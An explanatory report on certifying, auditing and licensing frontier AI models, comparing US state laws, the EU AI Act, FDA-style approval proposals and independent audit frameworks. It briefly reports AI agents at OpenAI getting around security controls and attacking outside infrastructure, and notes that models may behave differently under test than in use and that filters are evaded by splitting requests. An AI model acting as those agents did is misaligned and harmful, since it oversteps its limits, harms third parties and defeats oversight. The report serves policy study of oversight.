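# Costs and safety effects of certifying and auditing AI systems before release

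## What certification, audit and documentation mean, and what the law now asks of AI developers

Certifying or auditing an AI system means checking the system, or the company behind it, against a stated standard. Governments have long required such checks on aircraft, medicines and medical devices. Proposals to extend them to AI mostly concern general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can put to many uses the developer never specified. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly favoured licensing the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws on such models, all less strict than licensing. Whether to go further depends largely on how much the checks cost compared with the engineering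 they govern, and on whether they make AI systems safer.

### The terms

Writers on AI policy use terms such as "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment. These activities are worth distinguishing because they differ considerably in cost and in what they can prevent.

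Documentation is the written record of how a developer built and tested a system and how it plans to control the risks. A quality management system is a company's written procedures for controlling design, testing, records and corrections. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model access to a mock company network and see whether it can break in. The result is evidence, but someone still has to decide what level of ability is unacceptable.

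An audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. An auditor may run evaluations, or may rely entirely on internal records and staff interviews. In certification, an authority or an accredited body formally finds that a product or an organisation meets a stated standard. Conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker does it alone or brings in an accredited outside body, which EU law calls a notified body. Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a product, such as a new medicine, until a government agency has judged the tests it requires.

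These instruments differ most in who judges. A developer that documents its own work or carries out its own conformity assessment judges itself. Auditors and notified bodies are outsiders, though the company they examine usually pays them. In an approval regime, the state judges. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives the usual reasons for preferring an outside review to an internal one: fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. It also warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and hiring an outsider does not remove that difficulty.

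They also differ in timing. A check before release can keep a faulty product from reaching anyone. A yearly audit examines a company's practices, and a developer that releases a model every few months may release several between audits. Duties that begin after an incident, such as reporting it to an authority, come too late to protect the first victims but may prevent further harm.

### How a rule can make a product safer

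A rule can improve safety in four ways. First, it can block a bad product, if the required test can distinguish bad products from good ones and someone has the power to refuse the product. Second, it can make firms run tests they would otherwise skip. Only the added testing counts as a gain, so a rule copied from the practice of careful companies changes little at those companies but may change a lot at a careless one. Third, it can inform buyers, who may avoid a poorly tested product if they read the disclosures and have an alternative. Fourth, it can create records that help investigators after a failure, when they need to know which version was running, what the developer had tested and who knew about the fault. A law that works well in one of these ways may do nothing in the others. For example, a duty to keep records doesn't block any product, and buyers learn little from an approval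 that an agency grants in secret except that it was granted.

### Three state laws in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the most capable models. CSIS reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the federal government access to their models before release. The binding rules come from the states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that all three state laws follow the same template. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The laws cover catastrophic harm, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in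 damage from one incident.

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and secure their models. They must also publish risk assessments and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours when people face imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who are whistleblowers. Developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to do so.

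*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The first year exposed a gap in that evidence. During research at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got around security controls and compromised outside infrastructure. *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company attacked. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) says it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. Much of what the public knows about such events comes from voluntary disclosures by companies.

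New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and an amending bill, S.8828, then brought it close to California's SB 53. As in California, developers must publish a safety framework, but they have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an ordinary incident. The final text is weaker than the first bill. According to CSIS, legislators dropped a duty to use outside evaluators after fierce opposition, and also removed whistleblower protection. California legislators similarly added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final version.

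Illinois requires a yearly independent audit under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, describes the audit requirement as the first in the nation. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to maintain a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fortune (2026) describes the audit as a review of whether developers comply with their own policies, which is narrower than the act's title suggests. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass by following it, though anyone who read the published framework could see how little it required.

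Other states have begun to regulate the auditors that an audit mandate requires. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, StateScoop). Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

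Another California bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), is still a proposal. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it, and would have 24 hours to report incidents like the Hugging Face one. Newsweek reports that California's emergency services office could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. A draft federal bill, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on model development for three years and could conflict with parts of AB 1.

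### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers far more than frontier models. Its most extensive requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment before selling it.

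Among the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, notified bodies, which are outside assessors, currently cover only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. Providers of the other listed systems assess themselves. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also clarify the rules for products covered by other EU safety law. If that law lets a manufacturer rely on official technical standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds a high-risk AI system to the product.

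Regulation 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, has postponed all of these high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed it in 2025 to simplify the Act, and the European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties on AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Legislators justified the delay by citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

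Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes substantially, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exemption applies to the type of system rather than to individual copies, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a stand-alone system in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without certification. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

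The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. CSIS describes two tiers. Providers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission's AI Office singles out a smaller one, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The upper threshold is a tenth of the American one. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, though new releases quickly make such counts outdated.

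The Act lets a provider run these evaluations itself. A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, commits signatories to outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe enough or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies objected that even with these exceptions, the commitment went beyond the Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, replied that developers should not "grade their own homework".

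Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce the model duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) says that the Commission may demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this remark a new step. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter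 #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Which of these laws require approval

All three state laws require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois also requires an audit, but none requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't require approval either, though a provider must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The table arranges the main duties by who judges and when, including those that have yet to take effect.

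| Who judges | Before release | Yearly or on request | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Risk assessments (all four laws); self-run conformity assessment (most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU) | Review of the safety framework | Incident report to the authority |
| An outside body | Conformity assessment by a notified body (EU, some high-risk systems) | Compliance audit (Illinois, from 2028) | No general duty |
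| The state | Conformity assessment by the Commission (EU, a few high-risk systems) | Document requests and model evaluations (EU) | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (EU) |

High-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment before they can be sold in the EU, and where a notified body takes part, this amounts to certification before release. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission itself carries it out before the system can go on sale, which is close to approval. Once the high-risk duties begin, this rule could cover a face-recognition product that a model developer built on its own model, although the underlying model could go on sale without such an assessment.

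## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of approval regulation think the main gap in current law is that general-purpose models do not need approval before release. Most want a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Some prefer the approach of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

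### Why supporters want a gate

Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, made an early case for government approval in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed banning the sale of certain complex and dangerous algorithms until a federal agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. The usual alternative is to let courts deal with harm afterwards, which Tutt expected them to do badly. Courts have no settled idea of what it means for an algorithm to be negligent, and they may be unable to trace a harm to a fault. If a hiring program rejects too many women, the cause could be a programming error, biased training data or chance. When one company writes the code, another sells the data and a customer adapts the result, it is also hard to say who should pay.

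Tutt would have left most algorithms alone and required approval only for the most opaque and risky ones. The agency could also attach conditions to an approval. For example, it might clear a driving program only for highways and penalise anyone who sold it for city streets.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, argues that the need for approval gives companies a stronger motive to comply than the threat of a fine. Large technology companies can budget for fines each year, but a company that fails to satisfy the FDA can't sell its drug. The report finds that the agency's power over a company peaks just before a drug reaches the market and drops sharply afterwards.

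The institute also argues that requiring approval produces knowledge. Before the FDA existed, people knew little about how most medicines worked, and companies had little reason to find out. A rigorous trial is expensive and may produce unfavorable results, while a competitor who skips it can start selling at once. Requiring every company to provide evidence before entering the market removes that advantage. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whom the institute cites, credits the agency with getting companies to do this research. The FDA also evaluates whether a drug works, which it needs to know to decide whether the risks are worth taking. AI policy has mostly focused on harms and assumed the benefits.

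This argument would hold even if the agency never refused anything. Doctors and insurers use the published evidence to turn down poor drugs that the agency approved, and researchers build on that evidence. AI has few such intermediaries so far. A law could require companies to test and publish without giving anyone the power to block a release, but then the penalty for poor work would again be a fine.

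AI Now does not say whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's approach best suits finished applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, because an agency can check whether they do a defined job. It suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for the general-purpose models underneath, whose uses nobody can list in advance. People who want the government to approve frontier models are therefore taking AI Now's argument further than the institute does.

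*We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should have to prove a frontier system safe. Its author, Javorsky, works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models. Javorsky's example is thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries when the FDA received an application for it in 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and refused to approve the drug despite heavy pressure from the company. Elsewhere, it caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 children or more.

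### What approval regulation consists of

The term "FDA-style" is often used loosely, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, offer a specific definition of approval regulation. Under it, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A rule that makes developers report test results but gives the regulator no veto falls outside the definition. So does a barrier to market entry that doesn't depend on required experiments.

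A company seeking approval for a new medicine first tests it on animals. It then gives the drug to healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects, and later to patients to see whether it is safe and works. The company submits the results in a very large dossier to a government agency, which decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the agency can order more trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

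A drug regulator needs trial results to decide whether to approve a product, so it can insist on how the company runs the trials. It also sets a higher bar for release than the company would set for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the cost of the regime comes from these trials rather than from the decision itself. The need for approval also gives companies a long-term reason to behave well. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next application. A frontier AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have at least as much reason to protect its reputation with a regulator.

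### Where the fit with frontier AI is weak

Carpenter and Ezell argue that government approval before release works for medicines because of conditions that took decades to develop. The regulator knows what the product is and who makes it, can observe the tests, can catch unapproved sales, and has a fair idea of what might go wrong. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after approval. A customer can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. An agency would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. These changes also make evidence harder to combine. Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but an accident with one modified model may be a poor guide to how another will behave. It is also unclear who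 should apply for approval, because the company that deploys a model may make the choices that matter most for safety, yet lack the expertise and access to test it properly.

The harms are harder to define too. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they have established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. Experts can list some disasters that frontier AI might cause, but they can't estimate how likely these are, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. The usual test is red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to regulators' stress tests of financial institutions. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers can likewise test only for dangers they can imagine.

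Refusing to approve an AI model may not contain the danger. Someone can steal the model before its release, another laboratory can build a similar one, and developers can move to countries with laxer rules. A failed drug, by contrast, usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that international agreement on minimum requirements would matter far more for AI than for medicines.

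Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they have agreed to do. Carpenter and Ezell report that companies made 85 commitments to further study drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later. Close supervision can also take many people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles to approval for frontier AI, and they think the lack of indicators may matter more.

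### What might make it work

They think neither obstacle is permanent. One response to theft and copying is to require approval earlier, for instance before a large training run or certain modifications, or before a company operates a large datacentre that trains and stores regulated models. Enforcement might be easier then, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it could notice. The high cost also keeps the number of developers small, though cheaper methods could change that.

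The drawback of requiring approval before a training run is that the agency has no model to test. It would have to base its decision on the developer's security arrangements and results with earlier or smaller models, which is closer to licensing a factory than to approving a drug.

Carpenter and Ezell put more hope in gradual learning. In 1906 Congress let federal officials act against bad medicines already on sale, but gave them no veto over new ones. It added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that a drug works. Pharmacology and statistics advanced over the same decades. Regulators eventually learned to accept early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see how long patients lived. Frontier AI would need a similar early sign that testers can measure before release and that reliably predicts later harm. Lighter rules, such as registration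 and incident reporting, could supply some of the data.

Learning from failure is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this, and say the worst risks may call for strict rules from the start. This is awkward for supporters of approval, because an agency would learn what to test for from the same incidents it exists to prevent.

### Whether the required test predicts harm

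The value of a government veto depends on how accurately the test behind it identifies dangerous models. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of which would cause serious harm. A test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the others would block eight dangerous models and nine harmless ones. A test that failed one model in ten at random would also block nine harmless models on average, but only one dangerous one. The other nine dangerous models would go on sale with a government approval that might make customers less careful.

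Tutt's proposed standard for self-driving cars is a good test because it measures fatal accidents, which are what the public cares about. A company would have to show, with 95 percent statistical confidence, that its software causes fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2012. That would take roughly 265 million miles of driving without a fatal accident, which is enormously expensive. No such test exists for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws cover. Testers can measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but they have to guess how often someone will use it for one and how much damage would follow. Models may also behave differently under test than in use.

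The thalidomide case complicates this reasoning. Kelsey had no test that predicted birth defects, but she made the company wait because its application contained too little evidence and there were some reports of nerve problems in patients. The birth defects then came to light in countries where the drug was already on sale. So an approval requirement can protect people without a predictive test, provided the maker bears the burden of proof and the delay allows time for evidence to emerge. But the evidence about thalidomide came from victims in other countries. Evidence about a new AI model would have to come from somewhere else, such as a limited release to a few closely monitored users.

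For frontier models, the argument that approval would force companies to test more and better is stronger than the argument that an agency could tell which models are safe. Approval could still be worthwhile for the improved testing, but its benefits would be smaller than the comparison with medicines suggests.

### Who supports approval now, and in what form

Several heads of AI companies called for government checks in the summer of 2026, though they disagreed about giving the government a veto over releases. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went furthest. According to Quartz (2026), it asked Congress in June to require independent safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as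 writing that the release of models that fall short should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Under a power to block, a release could go ahead unless the government objected, so it is not quite approval regulation. Anthropic (2026) also admits that the evaluation of frontier AI is a young discipline, and that the company is more confident about some parts of its proposal than others.

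OpenAI has moved away from the licensing it favoured in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's latest proposal could not block a release. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led international forum, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) likens to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comes closest to answering the objection about tests. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Until then, developers would not have to submit even a dangerous model. The cognitive scientist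 Gary Marcus, who had suggested an FDA-like regime to Congress in 2023, welcomed the plan, but in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* he considers it critical that testing be broad and mandatory. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, also wants an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in October in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*.

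US Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are backing a bill that would require government approval before development. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, a term the department would define. Companies would also have to give the department access to their datacentres, and the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

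The Trump administration rejects formal licensing but has already held back models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. In July, departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration would not require formal licences, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). A month later, officials reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

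Few supporters of approval would say the June order is what they want. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, it was a veto without the required experiments, so it gave developers no standard to work towards and no particular reason to learn more about their models. A regime with both the veto and the experiments would probably need an act of Congress. Just Security points out that the president can't lawfully impose mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and expects the courts to stop any attempt.

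## The case for independent audits instead of a licence

The June order against Anthropic left a factual dispute that nobody could resolve. Officials had flagged a technique in Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, but showed almost none of their evidence. Anthropic denied that the technique was dangerous and said that rival models could do the same. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, complained that the country had no neutral way to settle the question.

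Supporters of independent audits want auditors to examine a developer's confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. The auditors could not stop a release, and regulators, customers, insurers and courts would decide what to do about a bad report.

### Trust but verify

California's SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer and colleagues explain that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their solution is to write the first rules so that they produce evidence for later ones. Once officials have checked what developers disclose, legislators can tighten the rules that prove too loose.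 A licensing law needs much of that evidence at the start, because an agency can't judge applications until it has decided what a safe model looks like.

The approach fails if nobody does the checking. The California report concluded that transparency needs independent verification, citing tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) uses this passage to criticize SB 53. Because the law doesn't require outside verification, ARI expects the state to enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and regard SB 53 as a first step.

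### What the auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for independent audits. Miles Brundage heads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several of the more than 40 co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI risks. They know the practical difficulties well, but some of their employers would gain from a larger market for audits.

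They want auditors to verify a developer's claims and also to judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Public disclosure can't replace audits, in their view, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full description of a safeguard, for example, would help people get around it. They prefer private auditors to government ones, both to keep one institution from controlling all oversight of AI and because agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists. Governments would still set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

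An audit would cover intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack, and unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files. It would also cover information security, including the theft of models, and what the paper calls emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The California and New York laws leave out this last category. The paper checks its four categories against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The only cases outside those categories involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. The paper deliberately excludes slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI.

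The audit would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still give a false picture of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor tests the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model.
- The developer changes the product after the test, perhaps by adding a tool or loosening a filter.
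- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when software chains many smaller steps together.
- The company protects its public service well and its internal network badly, so a thief can copy the model and run it without safeguards.

Auditors would therefore also study how the company uses its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Unexplained heavy computing could point to a model the company has not disclosed. Interviews might reveal that managers press the safety team to approve releases early. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal research, so auditors who examined only released models would have had no reason to look at the systems involved.

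### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The dates in the table are forecasts they made in January 2026, and those for levels 3 and 4 assume heavy investment in the necessary tools.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor may see | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
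|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an outside connection and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its practices | Already |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
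| 3 (high) | Several years | All models in full; training data; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; the hardware itself; sites, at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Levels 1 and 2 are suited to finding mistakes and neglect, but a company determined to deceive its auditor could probably do so at either level. Level 3 should catch most concealment. Level 4 draws on arms control and might one day support an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would have to assume the other was trying to cheat.

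The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. It counts a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first level 1 audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. The paper acknowledges that some other industries would not consider such a limited check an audit.

Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, about $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. For a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. They don't separately estimate the cost of the time the developer's own staff would have to spend on the audit. They warn that a small startup unable to manage even a level 1 audit might decide not to launch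 its product.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that a filter on its chatbot blocks requests for help with making biological weapons.

At level 1, the auditor might have three weeks. It first switches the filter off to check that the model answers the requests the filter is meant to block, because if the model refuses them anyway, the test can't show whether the filter works. It then switches the filter on and sends 300 varied requests from a private collection, and none gets through. If 1 percent of such requests succeeded, all 300 would fail only about one time in 20. But attackers pick whatever wording works, so the auditor also has specialists try to break the filter. If they fail, the auditor can report that it found no way past the filter in three weeks, though a more skilled attacker might still succeed. The auditor also has to take the developer's word that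 customers use the version it tested.

At level 2, the auditor has months and can check more of this for itself. It reruns some of the developer's tests and looks for unfavourable results the developer left out. It compares the tested model with the public one, reads incident records and interviews the people who run the filter. It might learn that the developer turns the filter off for a few large customers, or that users evade it by splitting a request among several accounts. The claim would then be misleading even though every test at level 1 supported it. If the auditor finds no such problem, it can conclude that the developer tested the filter as described and was using it in the products examined, but it still can't rule out a hidden version without the filter.

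Neither audit can settle whether blocking 99 percent of these requests would be enough.

### What makes an assessment useful

Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. But Brundage and colleagues note that most laws require a developer to have a safety policy and specify little about what the policy must achieve. If the policy makes only trivial claims, verifying them is of little use. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors apply industry best practice as well, though they concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet.

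An audit can also check the wrong things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Access alone doesn't solve these problems, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. By September 2026 several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out terms for this. Evaluators should control what they write, and no payment should depend on what they find. Companies should admit several evaluating organisations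 and let them make their disagreements known.

### Conclusions that lapse

A developer can change a model's tools or filters within days of an audit, so Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and filter settings, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion if any of these changed materially. If the developer in the example loosened its filter, the finding would lapse until the auditor had looked again. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use automatic monitoring for the fastest changes.

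It is hard to decide which changes to a product should cancel an auditor's conclusions. If every small update does, the auditor can never keep up, but if the rule is too loose, customers rely on findings that no longer apply. According to the paper, the field has no consensus on this yet. One simple aid would be to station auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants.

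### Who audits the auditors

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about as much for consulting as for auditing before its accounting fraud came to light. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors and could fine them or revoke their accreditation. To check an audit, it might have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Several governments could share the power to appoint its board, so that no one country controlled it.

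The proposed accreditation would start with basic training in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add specialist certificates in fields such as biosecurity. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and suggest training academics to join them. The European think tank interface wants the EU to use grants and competitions to increase the number of qualified people.

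California has taken a smaller step with its register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the register, a year after Illinois's audit duty begins. OpenAI supported the law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it because national and international standards were still developing and a separate Californian regime could add to confusion.

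Independence may be harder to secure than competence. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member, wrote the AEF-1 standard, and Brundage and colleagues rely on it for several of their safeguards. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for the company they are evaluating or have a job offer from it. The standard also cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back.

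Brundage and colleagues concede that a fee independent of the result isn't enough if the auditor expects to lose future work by writing a critical report. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best, apart from a few studies such as a field experiment with auditors in India.

### Too weak, or too easy to game

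Supporters of approval regulation object that an auditor without a veto could find a model dangerous and be unable to stop its release. In August, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) made the related argument that a system dependent on voluntary transparency "is not a safety system". Brundage and colleagues reply that audits should complement regulation rather than replace it. They doubt that market pressure will be enough, partly because some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, sell little or nothing. Governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems for uses such as health and defence, and legislators could require audits above some threshold. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular mandate.

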